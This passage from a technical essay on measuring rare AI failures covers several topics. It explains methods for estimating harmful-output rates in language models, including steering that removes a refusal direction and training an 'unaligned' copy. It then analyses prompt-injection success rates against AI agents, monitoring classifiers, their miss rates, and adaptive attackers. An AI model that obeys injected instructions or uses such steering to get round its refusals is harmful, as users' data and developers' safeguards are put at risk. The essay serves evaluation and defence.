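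The margin of error is the statistical uncertainty in the tested regions, weighted by their share of use, plus the entire share of use that falls in regions with neither a proof nor a test. If such regions make up 0.1% of use, testing elsewhere cannot bring the margin below 0.1%.

#### What the experiments found

DiSE did best when the condition of interest was rare and confined to a few regions. One experiment used a program that flags unusually heavy loads, which occur in about 0.67% of its inputs. DiSE and plain sampling each had to decide whether the true rate was above or below a given limit. DiSE needed about 520 runs, even when the limit was very close to the true rate. Plain sampling had not decided after 200,000 runs when the limit was within 0.05 percentage points of the true rate. For conditions that occur in more than about 1% of inputs, plain sampling took less computation, because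 DiSE also has to call the solver.

Ray and Thakkar then compared three strategies on 126 small programs from a software verification competition.

| Strategy | Median margin of error | Programs with an exact answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling only | 0.0005 | 0 |
| Proof only | 0.043 | 51 |
| DiSE | 0.0030 | 59 |

DiSE was more precise than proof alone on 50 programs, equally precise on 71 and less precise on five. It was more precise than sampling alone on 64 programs and less precise on 62. Sampling alone had the smallest median margin, partly because many of the rates were close to zero, where its intervals are narrow. The main advantage of adding proof is therefore that it can give an exact answer, which sampling never does.

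These results fall far short of what certifying a safety-critical system would require. A median margin of 0.003 is 300 times too wide for a claim of 10⁻⁵, and the figures for 10⁻⁹ were calculated, not measured in an experiment. All the programs had few enough possible inputs for a computer to list them all. The competition supplied no operational profiles, so Ray and Thakkar assumed that small numbers were more common than large ones. They began with 601 programs and excluded 475, including 147 that exceeded the time limit and 158 that used features DiSE cannot handle.

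#### Applying the method to a network

DiSE works on ordinary programs that calculate with whole numbers, but its underlying theorem could also apply to neural networks. The theorem requires a proving step that never classifies a region as safe if it contains a failure, and a network verifier would meet this requirement if it handled rounding correctly. ACAS Xu looks like a good candidate because it has only five inputs, so its input space is easy to divide into boxes. If verifiers could prove the network safe in boxes containing 99% of real encounters, and 1.5 million simulated encounters from the other 1% produced no failures, the bound on the failure rate would be 2 × 10⁻⁸ per encounter, a hundred times lower than the same number of simulations could support alone. Engineers would first have to define correct advice for the whole input range, which the ten existing properties do not do.

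Proof also reduces how much the engineers need to know about the operational profile. No input inside the proved boxes fails, so it doesn't matter how often each one occurs. The engineers still need to know what share of real use falls outside the boxes and how those inputs are distributed. If that share were 3% instead of 1%, the bound would triple. An attacker who could choose the inputs would send only ones outside the boxes, which would eliminate the hundredfold reduction in the bound.

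## Language models: estimating harmful outputs too rare to see in testing

No verifier can yet prove that a large language model never gives a harmful answer, so developers have to sample its answers. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues measured how much the result depends on the number of answers sampled per request. They sent 313 harmful requests from the public test set StrongREJECT, none of them jailbreaks, to five models trained to refuse such requests. For each request, they collected one greedy answer, in which the model always chose its most probable next word, and then 10,000 randomly sampled answers. A separate judge model scored every answer for harmfulness.

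| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A developer who tested Llama-3.1-8B with one greedy answer to each of 313 requests would have found five harmful answers. With 10,000 random answers per request, about 232 of the requests (74.0%) produced at least one harmful answer. This percentage is not a failure rate, because a request that produced one harmful answer in 10,000 counts the same as one that produced 5,000.

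### Rare inputs and rare outputs

A failure can be rare because few inputs trigger it, or because the model seldom produces it in response to any one input. Suppose model A always fails on one request in 10,000 and never on the others, while model B has a one-in-10,000 chance of failing each time it receives any request. If users send each request once, both models have a failure rate of one in 10,000. A tester who sends 10,000 random requests once each has a 63% chance of seeing at least one failure, whichever model is being tested. A tester who instead sends one request 10,000 times has the same chance of seeing model B fail, but will almost certainly miss the fault in model A.

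The difference also matters after testing. The developer of model A can look for the bad requests and block them, but model B has none to block, and anyone who keeps asking it will eventually get a harmful answer. Testing with greedy answers removes the randomness from the outputs, so it can reveal faults like model A's but hide faults like model B's.

### Sampling from an unsafe version of the model

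If a request has a 10⁻⁴ chance of drawing a harmful answer, 500 ordinary samples will contain one only about 5% of the time. Importance sampling draws the answers from a different model, in which failures are common, and then corrects for the switch. Let p(x) be the probability that the original model writes answer x, and q(x) the probability that the unsafe version writes it. Let h(x) be 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if not. After k answers from the unsafe version,

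estimated rate = (1/k) × sum of h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

The ratio p(x)/q(x) is the answer's weight. If the unsafe version is 5,000 times as likely as the original to write a harmful answer, that answer counts as 1/5,000 of a failure. If 250 of 500 answers are harmful and each has this weight, the estimate is 250 / (500 × 5,000) = 10⁻⁴. As long as the unsafe version can produce every harmful answer the original can, the estimate is unbiased, meaning its errors average out over many repetitions.

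Angell and colleagues made the unsafe version by steering, which means changing a model's activations (the numbers its neurons pass on) while it writes. They averaged the activations for 128 harmful requests and for 128 harmless ones, then subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction associated with refusing, and removing some of it from the activations makes the model refuse less often.

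Removing too much makes the steered model's answers unlike the original's, which makes the weights vary wildly. Angell and colleagues therefore tune how much to remove and blend the steered model's word probabilities with the original's. After a certain number of words, they switch to the original model for the rest of the answer. The words after the switch do not change the weight because their probabilities are the same as the original model's.

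The paper reports that this method matches plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and can estimate rates near 10⁻⁴ from 500 samples. The evidence is weakest for the rarest failures. The reference estimates used 10,000 ordinary samples, which at a rate of 10⁻⁴ contain one failure on average. One failure in 10,000 gives a 95% interval from 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ to 5.6 × 10⁻⁴, which is too wide to be a strong check on the method's estimates. The method also needs access to the model's parameters, so outsiders can't use it on a closed model.

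A request's wording can also greatly change the estimated rate. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated rate for Llama-3.1-8B was 1.3 × 10⁻⁷, but the worst of 25 rewordings had a rate of 0.28, about two million times higher.

### How an unbiased estimate can still mislead

Suppose the original model can fail on a request in two ways. It gives plain instructions with probability 2 × 10⁻⁵ and hides them in a story with probability 8 × 10⁻⁵, so its failure rate is 10⁻⁴. The steered version gives plain instructions 40% of the time but writes the story only once in 10,000 answers. Each plain answer has a weight of 0.00005, and each story has a weight of 0.8.

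In about 95% of test runs with 500 samples, no story appears. The tester sees about 200 plain failures, all with the same small weight, and estimates a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, a fifth of the true rate, with an apparent error of about 5%. In most of the other runs, a single story raises the estimate to about 1.6 × 10⁻³, sixteen times too high. The estimates average to the true rate over all runs, even though hardly any single run gives an estimate close to it.

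Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, give a formula that separates the two sources of error:

(typical error / true rate)² = (1/k) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r].

Here r is the share of the unsafe version's answers that are failures. D measures how much its mix of failures differs from the original's, and is zero if the mixes are the same. In the story example, r is 0.4 and D is about 2,560, so the typical error is 3.6 times the true rate. Plain sampling would have a typical error of 4.5 times the true rate, so steering reduces the error very little even though 40% of its samples are failures. If the mixes had been the same, the typical error would have been about 5% of the true rate.

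The tester can't detect this from the weights, because a sample without a story gives no sign that stories exist. Yang and colleagues make the same point about their own method, which uses a signal related to the failure to train a copy of the model to fail more often, while penalising it for drifting from the original. For an agent that might gain extra permissions and then delete important data, the signal could be the delete command. A signal that also covers harmless cases wastes samples, but one that misses some of the ways to fail is worse, because the copy may then almost never produce those failures.

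They tested the method on more than 300 events with independently established rates, some as low as 10⁻⁹, in two fairly small models. For events between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ that depend on certain tokens (words or word fragments) appearing in the output, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, after accounting for training. With 128 samples per estimate on the smaller model, 95% of runs typically came within a factor of about 16 of the true rate, which is impressive for so few samples. However, a computer can check for a token far more easily than it can recognise harm.

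An outside test of the steering method went less well. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) ran the method on Llama-3.1-8B with 1,024 samples per estimate. Averaged over five runs, its estimates missed the reference rate by 31% for disinformation, 44% for hate and harassment, and 129% for illegal goods. But their steered model gave harmful answers to the disinformation request only 2.3% of the time, compared with 2.6% for the original model. A steered model that fails no more often than the original can't reduce the number of samples needed, so they probably used worse settings than Angell and colleagues did. The result still shows that the method depends heavily on tuning.

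Liu and colleagues propose a method that needs no unsafe version of the model. The original model writes many answers in parallel. At intervals, a program groups the unfinished answers by how they seem likely to end, copies some from sparse groups and drops some from crowded ones. It adjusts the answers' weights so that each group keeps its total probability, which makes the estimate unbiased even if the grouping is poor. In a test on toxic stories, which occurred at a rate of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵, the best versions of the method needed about half as many samples as plain sampling, but the typical error of a single run was still larger than the rate.

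The method has a clearer advantage if the developer later widens the definition of harm. In another toxic-story test, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold and reused their samples. The steering method's estimate was then 58% too low, because its samples concentrated on stories that met the old definition. The best versions of their own method were off by 1–2%.

### Failures that only rare inputs trigger

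Research on estimating such small probabilities in language models began with rare inputs. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) called the problem low probability estimation. Wu and Hilton fed random text, such as strings of English words, to transformers with one, two or four layers and estimated how often a given token would be the model's most probable next one. To find the true rates, they ran about 4.3 billion inputs through each model for each of eight kinds of text. They then picked tokens with rates between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ and allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs, in which plain sampling would almost always find nothing.

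Wu and Hilton compared importance sampling, which searches for inputs that produce the token, with activation extrapolation, which needs no example of the failure. Activation extrapolation uses the model's activations on ordinary inputs to estimate how often they would reach values that produce the token. One version splits each set of activations into two parts and recombines every first part with every second part, so n inputs yield n² artificial cases. The estimate is accurate only if the two parts vary independently. Importance sampling did better overall, but they kept working on extrapolation because a search may fail to find inputs that produce the token.

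They also had to decide how to score a wrong estimate. If the true rate is 10⁻⁷, estimates of 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁸ are both wrong by a factor of ten, but the lower one is more dangerous. Their score is

true/estimate − ln(true/estimate) − 1.

The scoring rule gives a penalty of 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. An estimate of zero gets an infinite penalty, and methods that fail to find a triggering input return zero. Wu and Hilton avoided infinite penalties by adjusting each method's estimates using the true rates, which a developer would not have.

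Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, work with the same range of probabilities and replace the score. For a true rate T and an estimate E, their penalty is

∫ (t − T) / (t + ε)^α dt, from t = T to t = E.

The small number ε keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero. When the exponent α is above 1.5, the formula penalizes underestimates more than equally large overestimates, and when α is below 1.5, it penalizes them less. With α = 2 and ε = 0, the formula gives Wu and Hilton's score.

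Which method performed better depended on α. Parulekar and Liu's method moves towards the failure in stages and multiplies the probabilities of passing each stage. It outperformed the recombination method in the one-layer and four-layer models when overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, recombination could perform better because it tends to overestimate. A cautious developer might prefer recombination for that reason, but this tendency doesn't establish, at any particular level of confidence, that the true probability is below the estimate.

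#### The same few problems, failed again and again

Engineers call a system "five nines" if it works 99.999% of the time. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) looked for a more efficient way to test such claims, using school maths problems. They wrote nine templates, each with about 100,000 variants that differ in names and numbers, and gave problems from these templates to three fairly small models. Each model answered a problem several times, and the researchers scored the majority answer.

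The failures clustered around particular values in the problems. In a problem about juggling balls, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures came from variants in which 2/7 of the golf balls were blue. In another, 81% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's failures came from variants with an area of 35, where it kept getting 35 × 43 wrong. Majority voting removes occasional mistakes but leaves those that a model makes nearly every time.

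Kim and colleagues use this pattern to do importance sampling over the problems. They start with random variants, see which values occur in the failures, and draw those values more often in the next round. After ten rounds, they weight the results to recover the failure rate for all variants. For Gemini on one template, with 16 answers per vote, this took 156 times fewer runs than plain sampling to reach the same precision. The largest reduction for any other combination of model and template was 17-fold, and some combinations showed no reduction. On the template with the 156-fold reduction, using four answers per vote gave almost no reduction, because random slips obscured the pattern.

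The measured failure rates are also too high for five nines (99.999% reliability), which allows a failure rate of only 0.001%. On one template, gpt-oss-20b failed 0.025% of the time and Qwen2.5-Math-7B failed 0.061% of the time, so both were more than 99.9% reliable.

### Forecasting from a small test to a large deployment

A developer with a thousand test queries may want to know how likely the worst of the next hundred thousand is to produce harmful behaviour. Jones and colleagues forecast this from each test query's elicitation probability, the probability that the query produces the behaviour. This probability is more informative than a single answer, because two queries that were both refused may have elicitation probabilities of 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁹.

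Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The tenfold increase in queries has shrunk the exponent by a third, from −6 to −4. If each further tenfold increase also shrinks it by a third, the worst of 10,000 queries should have a probability of about 10⁻²·⁷, or 0.2%, and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7%.

To fit this pattern to data, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score ψ = −ln(−ln p). They take the ten highest scores in the test and fit the line

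ln(1/n) = aψ + b,

where 1/n is the share of queries that score at least ψ. Extending the line to a larger n gives the forecast. The justification comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the upper ends of very different distributions take one of three shapes. For one of them, the Gumbel shape, the line is straight, and Jones and colleagues assume that it applies.

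Jones and colleagues tested the method on queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all test sizes, the share was 72% and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. The forecasts outside the factor of ten must therefore have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, while a 95% upper bound may be too low in at most 5%, so the forecasts are estimates, not upper bounds. Jones and colleagues leave measures of uncertainty to future work.

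Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which can be computed in a single run of the model. That probability leaves out answers that give the same information in other words. A smaller test instead checked at least 100 sampled answers to each of 10,000 queries for a key term. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. Angell and colleagues suggest estimating the elicitation probabilities with importance sampling, because it counts every wording that the judge recognises.

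The forecast also assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, so it can't predict the effect of new users or adaptive attackers.

### Turning importance sampling into an upper bound

Importance sampling can produce a real upper bound under stricter conditions. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, did this for simulated physical systems, including a car's adaptive cruise control. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* explains the procedure. The tester draws some cases from a high-risk region and the rest from normal operation. If a share s comes from normal operation, no case can have a weight above 1/s. A formula called an empirical Bernstein inequality can then turn the weighted results into an upper bound that holds for any number of samples. In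 Dietrich and colleagues' case studies, the bounds were tighter than those from standard sampling.

A language-model developer would have to mix the two models answer by answer, choosing at the start of each one which model will write it. Angell and colleagues instead blend the models at every token. With an equal blend, each token can double the weight, so a 100-token answer could have a weight of up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, which is too high to give a useful bound.

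Even with whole-answer mixing, the bound cannot fall as fast as the estimate. If the unsafe version never produces a certain kind of failure, only answers from the original model can reveal it. Of k answers, s × k come from the original model, so by the rule of three the tester can't rule out a rate below about 3/(s × k). With 500 answers, half from the original model, that limit is 1.2%, or 120 times the 10⁻⁴ rate that Angell and colleagues could estimate from 500 samples. To support an upper bound of 10⁻⁴, the developer still needs about 30,000 answers from the original model, or a convincing argument that the unsafe version can produce every kind of failure.

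| Method | Result | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling with the rule of three | Upper bound | Independent samples that match real use |
| Steered model, Angell and colleagues | Estimate | The steered model covers the original's failures |
| Trained unsafe copy, Yang and colleagues | Estimate | The training signal covers every way to fail |
| Copying promising answers, Liu and colleagues | Estimate | Enough samples to reach the failures |
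| Activation extrapolation, Wu and Hilton | Estimate | The fitted pattern holds far from the data |
| Failure-seeking maths tests, Kim and colleagues | Approximate confidence interval | Enough observed failures, concentrated on few inputs |
| Forecast from the ten highest scores, Jones and colleagues | Estimate | A straight line, and unchanged queries |
| Importance sampling with limited weights, Dietrich and colleagues | Upper bound | A faithful simulator and a known operational profile |

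Kim and colleagues checked their 99% intervals on 100 repeated samples and reported only settings in which 98–100% of the intervals contained the true rate. They knew the true rate because they had already run the models on all the variants. A developer who does not know the true failure rate could not make the same check.

### The judge's mistakes set a floor

When these methods rely on an automated judge, its false alarms can easily outnumber the real failures. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer once in 100,000 times, and the judge catches every one but also flags one safe answer in 1,000. In a million answers, the judge would flag about 10 harmful ones and 1,000 safe ones, so about 99% of its flags would be false alarms. The measured failure rate would be about 1 in 1,000, a hundred times the true rate. Importance sampling doesn't help, because it estimates how often the judge would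 flag the original model's answers, including the safe ones.

This could affect the results for repeated sampling. If a judge wrongly flags one safe answer in 10,000, a request with 10,000 safe answers has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. The figure of 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B could therefore be partly due to false alarms. The results for Olmo-3-7B suggest that the judge's false-alarm rate is lower than one in 10,000. The judge flagged an answer to only 17.9% of that model's requests, which implies a rate of at most about 2 × 10⁻⁵ if every safe answer is equally likely to cause a false alarm. But the rate could be higher for Llama if its safe answers are harder to judge.

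Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) face the same problem at Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. When necessary, they correct for it by subtracting the judge's false-alarm rate from the measured rate, then dividing the result by the judge's catch rate minus its false-alarm rate.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses an equivalent correction and adds a confidence interval. The correction is sensitive to small errors in the false-alarm rate. In the example above, it subtracts a false-alarm rate of 0.001 from a measured rate of 0.00101 to get a true rate of 0.00001, so even a 1% error in the false-alarm rate is as large as the true rate.

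Feng and colleagues widen their margin to allow for that error, but this requires a very large number of human labels when failures are this rare. With a limit of 10⁻⁵ and a false-alarm rate of 10⁻³, their formula requires people to label about 27 million safe answers before a flawless model has a 50% chance of passing. Without the judge, people could support the same limit at 95% confidence by checking 300,000 answers and finding no failures.

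It takes less work to have people check only the alarms. In the example, they would read about 1,010 answers out of a million and find the 10 real failures. But they would not see failures that the judge misses. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a judge for AI agents that handle transactions and reports that it caught roughly 18–22% of failure patterns. If a judge catches one failure in five, n answers without a confirmed failure support an upper bound of 15/n on the failure rate, so a bound of 10⁻⁵ takes 1.5 million answers. This calculation requires people to have measured the judge's catch rate on real failures, because without that measurement a judge's report of zero failures puts no limit on the true rate.

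## AI agents tested against prompt injection: what a measured success rate of zero means

Most of the failures discussed so far are accidental, but people also try to make AI agents fail. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content that an agent reads, and the agent may obey them. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a web page about baking bread. The page contains an instruction, invisible to human readers, for AI assistants to end with a joke about ducks. The injection succeeds if the agent ends its summary with a duck joke.

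The joke does no harm, but the same method could make an agent with access to someone's email forward private messages to a stranger. A language model receives the user's request and the web page as one stream of text, and nothing in that stream reliably separates instructions from text the model is only meant to read. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a language model, adds that the attacker doesn't have to choose a victim. One email sent to a thousand inboxes can work on every agent that summarises it.

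### How developers measure attack success

The attack success rate is the share of attacks in a test that achieve their goal. Each test scenario has a task for the agent, a place for the attacker's text and a forbidden action, such as sending a file to an outside address. In Anthropic's browser tests, a program checks whether the forbidden action took place.

Developers publish the results in system cards, the reports on abilities and risks that accompany new models. They report the share of attack attempts that succeed and the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. Anthropic ran Fable 5.1 without safeguards ten times on each of 110 browser scenarios, and 29 of the 1,100 attempts (2.6%) succeeded. Those 29 successes occurred in ten scenarios, or 9.1% of the 110.

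The table shows Anthropic's results from September 2026 for Fable 5.1 and an earlier model, Opus 5, both using extended thinking (reasoning at length before acting). Each cell gives the share of attempts that succeeded, then the number of scenarios with at least one success. The safeguards in the first three rows are probes, which inspect incoming content for hidden instructions. The browser test used auto mode, which adds a classifier that blocks dangerous actions.

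| Test (attempts per scenario) | Fable 5.1, no safeguards | Fable 5.1, safeguards | Opus 5, no safeguards | Opus 5, safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, first attacker (200) | 9.26% (31 of 40) | 2.05% (18 of 40) | 2.68% (27 of 40) | 0.39% (11 of 40) |
| Coding, stronger attacker (200) | 56.87% (38 of 40) | 12.80% (36 of 40) | 90.93% (40 of 40) | 18.21% (40 of 40) |
| Graphical interface (200) | 0.07% (2 of 14) | 0.07% (2 of 14) | 0.18% (1 of 14) | 0.18% (1 of 14) |
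| Web browser (10) | 2.64% (10 of 110) | 0% (0 of 110) | 2.09% (7 of 110) | 0% (0 of 110) |

These rates describe whole systems, and a system can contain more than one model. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5.1 as possibly about hacking, the request goes to an older model, Opus 4.8. In the first coding test, this happened to 95% of the requests that received a valid response. No attack succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The 9.26% is therefore the right figure for users of the product, but it mostly measures Opus 4.8.

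Anthropic has also updated the product since this measurement. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the new version on 9 November, and a bound for Fable 5.1 does not carry over to Fable 5.2.

### Repeated attempts and unequal targets

An attacker whose first attempt fails can usually try again. Gray Swan, a security firm, worked with the British and American governments' AI testing institutes and several developers to build a benchmark from attacks that people had submitted to public competitions. On its first edition, Anthropic reported that a single attempt succeeded against Opus 5 0.2% of the time, and that an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. If every attempt had an independent 0.2% chance, the second figure would be

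1 − (1 − 0.002)¹⁵ ≈ 3.0%.

Rounding explains most of this gap, since a true rate of 0.15% would give 2.2%, but it can't explain the larger gaps in other tests. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for one, ten and 100 attempts with very strong attacks. VentureBeat reports figures for Opus 4.6 working through a graphical interface, with extended thinking and no safeguards.

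| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Reported success | Success if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | nearly 100% |

The likely reason is that some targets are much easier than others. If a share pᵢ of attempts on target i succeed, the success rate after k attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ over all targets. For a given average pᵢ, this rate cannot exceed the rate for equally easy targets, and it falls further below that as the targets become more unequal. The easy targets tend to be compromised early, so later attempts are spent on the hard ones.

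For Opus 4.6, the 78.6% corresponds to 11 of 14 scenarios, and Anthropic's later tests of graphical interfaces also use 14. So all 200 attempts probably failed in three scenarios. With safeguards on, the figure was 57.1%, or 8 of 14. By the rule of three, even a scenario in which all 200 attempts failed could have a success rate of up to 1.5% per attempt, so an attacker with thousands of attempts might still succeed.

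Two published points only loosely constrain an attacker's chance of success after many more attempts. The figures for Opus 5 fit an agent against which 6% of attempts succeed on one target in 30 and none succeed on the rest. They also fit an agent against which every attempt succeeds on seven targets in 10,000 and 0.13% of attempts succeed on every other target. After 200 attempts, the attacker's chance of success would be 3.3% against the first agent and 23% against the second.

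The difference matters to an attacker who wants one particular victim. An attacker who sends one email each to 100,000 people can expect 200 successes at a rate of 0.2%, even if some targets are more vulnerable than others. For this kind of attack, the single-attempt rate is the right one to multiply by the number of encounters. A customer with sensitive files may worry more about being the one target in 30.

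The single-attempt rate also depends on which attacks the benchmark includes. Gray Swan later added nine scenarios and about 670 attacks to its benchmark, and the attack success rate against Opus 5 rose to 0.4% for one attempt and 4.8% for 15. Some requests in the later test were passed to Opus 4.8, which may account for part of the rise. On the same version of the benchmark, the rates for Fable 5.1 were 0.1% and 1.0%.

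### No successes in 720 attempts

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for many users of its coding agent, Claude Code. The agent had previously asked its user to approve each risky action, and users approved 97% of these requests. In auto mode, a classifier decides instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a prompt injection test that the company commissioned from an outside firm, Trajectory Labs. The firm kept its 72 scenarios hidden from Anthropic and ran each one ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in the corresponding mode of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, 42 of 720 attempts (5.83%) succeeded.

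What the zero establishes for any one of these models depends on how many separate trials the 720 runs contain. If all the runs were independent, the 95% upper bound on the success rate would be

1 − 0.05^(1/720) ≈ 0.42%.

If the ten runs of each scenario always succeed or fail together, repeating a scenario adds no information, so the test has only 72 independent trials and the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/72) ≈ 4.1%.

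The truth is probably somewhere between these extremes, and the browser test of Fable 5.1 suggests where. If its 29 successes had been independent, they would have been spread over about 26 scenarios, but they occurred in only ten. In those ten, about three in ten attempts succeeded. If vulnerable scenarios in the Trajectory Labs test behave the same way, a bound of 4.1% on the share of scenarios that are vulnerable implies a bound of about 1.2% on the share of attempts that succeed. This figure is rough, because the browser result comes from a different test with the safeguards switched off.

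The 72 scenarios may not be independent either. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a study of two automated attack tools. One found 7,132 working attacks on a small model and the other found 4,282. The researchers retrained a copy of the model on each collection, then tested both copies with attacks that neither had seen. Attacks succeeded on up to 19 of 40 tasks against the copy trained on the larger collection, compared with 11 against the other copy. Three of the study's four set-ups showed the same pattern.

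The researchers explain this by saying that the tools kept rewording a few tricks, so a larger set of attacks added copies but little variety. The samples are small, but possible repetition matters for any count of attacks. If 72 scenarios contained only ten distinct techniques, and each technique either worked or didn't, zero successes would leave an upper bound of 26% on the share of techniques that work. Testing three models doesn't add techniques, because all three faced the same scenarios.

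#### Which part of the system earned the zero

In the same test, Anthropic reports an average attack success rate of 0.09% for its latest models with auto mode switched off. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to about two successes in 2,160 attempts. Even if auto mode had no effect, the chance of seeing no successes in another 2,160 independent attempts would be about one in seven. The models already resisted nearly all of these attacks without auto mode, so the result is weak evidence of how much auto mode adds.

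Tests aimed at auto mode itself produced failures. In one study, Anthropic showed 1,053 paid testers a clearly dangerous command among the agent's ordinary requests for approval. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands and let 116 through. In another test, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of coding work. Auto mode's classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. Anthropic warns that these attacks are harsher than real traffic, so the 7% is not a miss rate for ordinary use.

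Anthropic correctly argues that an attack has to defeat both the probes and the classifier. But their failure rates can't simply be multiplied, because both may fail on the same attacks, just as Knight and Leveson found that separately written programs failed on the same inputs. The study with paid testers shows the same effect between human and automated review. If the two had failed independently, the humans would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, but they caught six.

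A system can have a real weakness even if no attack succeeds in testing. Later, in September, Anthropic reported one success in 1,100 browser attempts against Fable 5 with auto mode on, after the system had handed the request to Opus 4.8. This was a different product from the one with no successes in 720 attempts, but the same underlying rate could produce both results. At a success rate of 0.09%, 720 independent attempts would all fail about half the time.

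In an earlier test, Opus 5 with auto mode withstood attacks in all 129 browser scenarios. With ten attempts at each scenario, the upper bound on the attack success rate is 0.23% if all attempts are independent and 2.3% if they are not. The title of The Decoder's article *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* therefore suggests more than the result supports. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, was more cautious about the Trajectory Labs result. He accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but wants more independent confirmation before believing that Anthropic has solved prompt injection.

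### Attackers who study the defence

All of these bounds assume that future attacks will resemble the ones in the test. But an adaptive attacker drops attacks that fail and develops those that come close to working, so the mix of attacks depends on the defence being tested. Testers therefore cannot sample this mix, the system's operational profile, in advance.

The attacks in the Trajectory Labs test were tuned against Opus 4.7, an older model that was not among those tested. The test therefore measured how well attacks designed for one model transfer to others with stronger defences. This is useful because many attackers will reuse old attacks, but the test didn't measure what happens when an attacker tunes attacks against auto mode.

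Anthropic's coding tests show how much a measured success rate can depend on the attacker. The tests used Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that learns from practice. Shade trained on the 40 test scenarios against earlier Claude models, then made 200 attempts per scenario against Opus 5 and succeeded in 2.68% of them. If those 8,000 attempts were independent, the upper bound on the success rate would be about 3.0%. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks, and it succeeded in 90.93% of attempts against the same model in the same scenarios. With probes on, the success rate was 0.39% for the first version and 18.21% for the stronger one.

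The first test had a statistical margin of about a third of a percentage point, but using a different attacker changed the result by 88 points. More attempts by the first attacker would have narrowed the margin without showing that the result depended so heavily on the attacker.

Anthropic rightly calls the stronger test highly permissive. The attacker practised on the same scenarios in which it was later tested, while a real attacker usually doesn't know how the target has set up its agent. A real attacker who tries repeatedly is also more likely to be detected. So neither 2.68% nor 90.93% is a forecast of real attacks. Encouragingly, none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself in the stronger test led to a successful attack. But the hacking classifier had let these requests through, so they may have contained the weaker attacks.

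Defences with near-zero measured attack success rates have later failed against attacks designed for them. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that auto mode failed this way in a handful of runs, within three weeks of the 0-in-720 result. Anthropic warns in its system cards that fixed collections of known attacks "can provide a false sense of security".

Developers therefore increasingly test with attackers that adapt. Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes running such attacks continuously against versions of its Gemini models and using the results to strengthen them. Adaptive attacks can succeed far more often than ready-made ones, even against a defence that works well. Zorz reports that the researchers who compared the two attack tools also built their own training method. Ready-made attacks succeeded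 against agents trained this way less than 0.5% of the time on average, but attackers that rewrote their text over about 250 tries broke up to 10% of a set of 40 especially weak tasks.

A measured success rate of zero is better evidence when the attacker adapts than when the test uses a fixed list of attacks, but it still applies only to one attacker with one budget. The number of attempts in such a test measures that attacker's effort. It can't be used in the rule of three to bound the success rate of an attacker with a better method, because the attempts are not a random sample of what that second attacker will do.

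### What hours without a bypass can support

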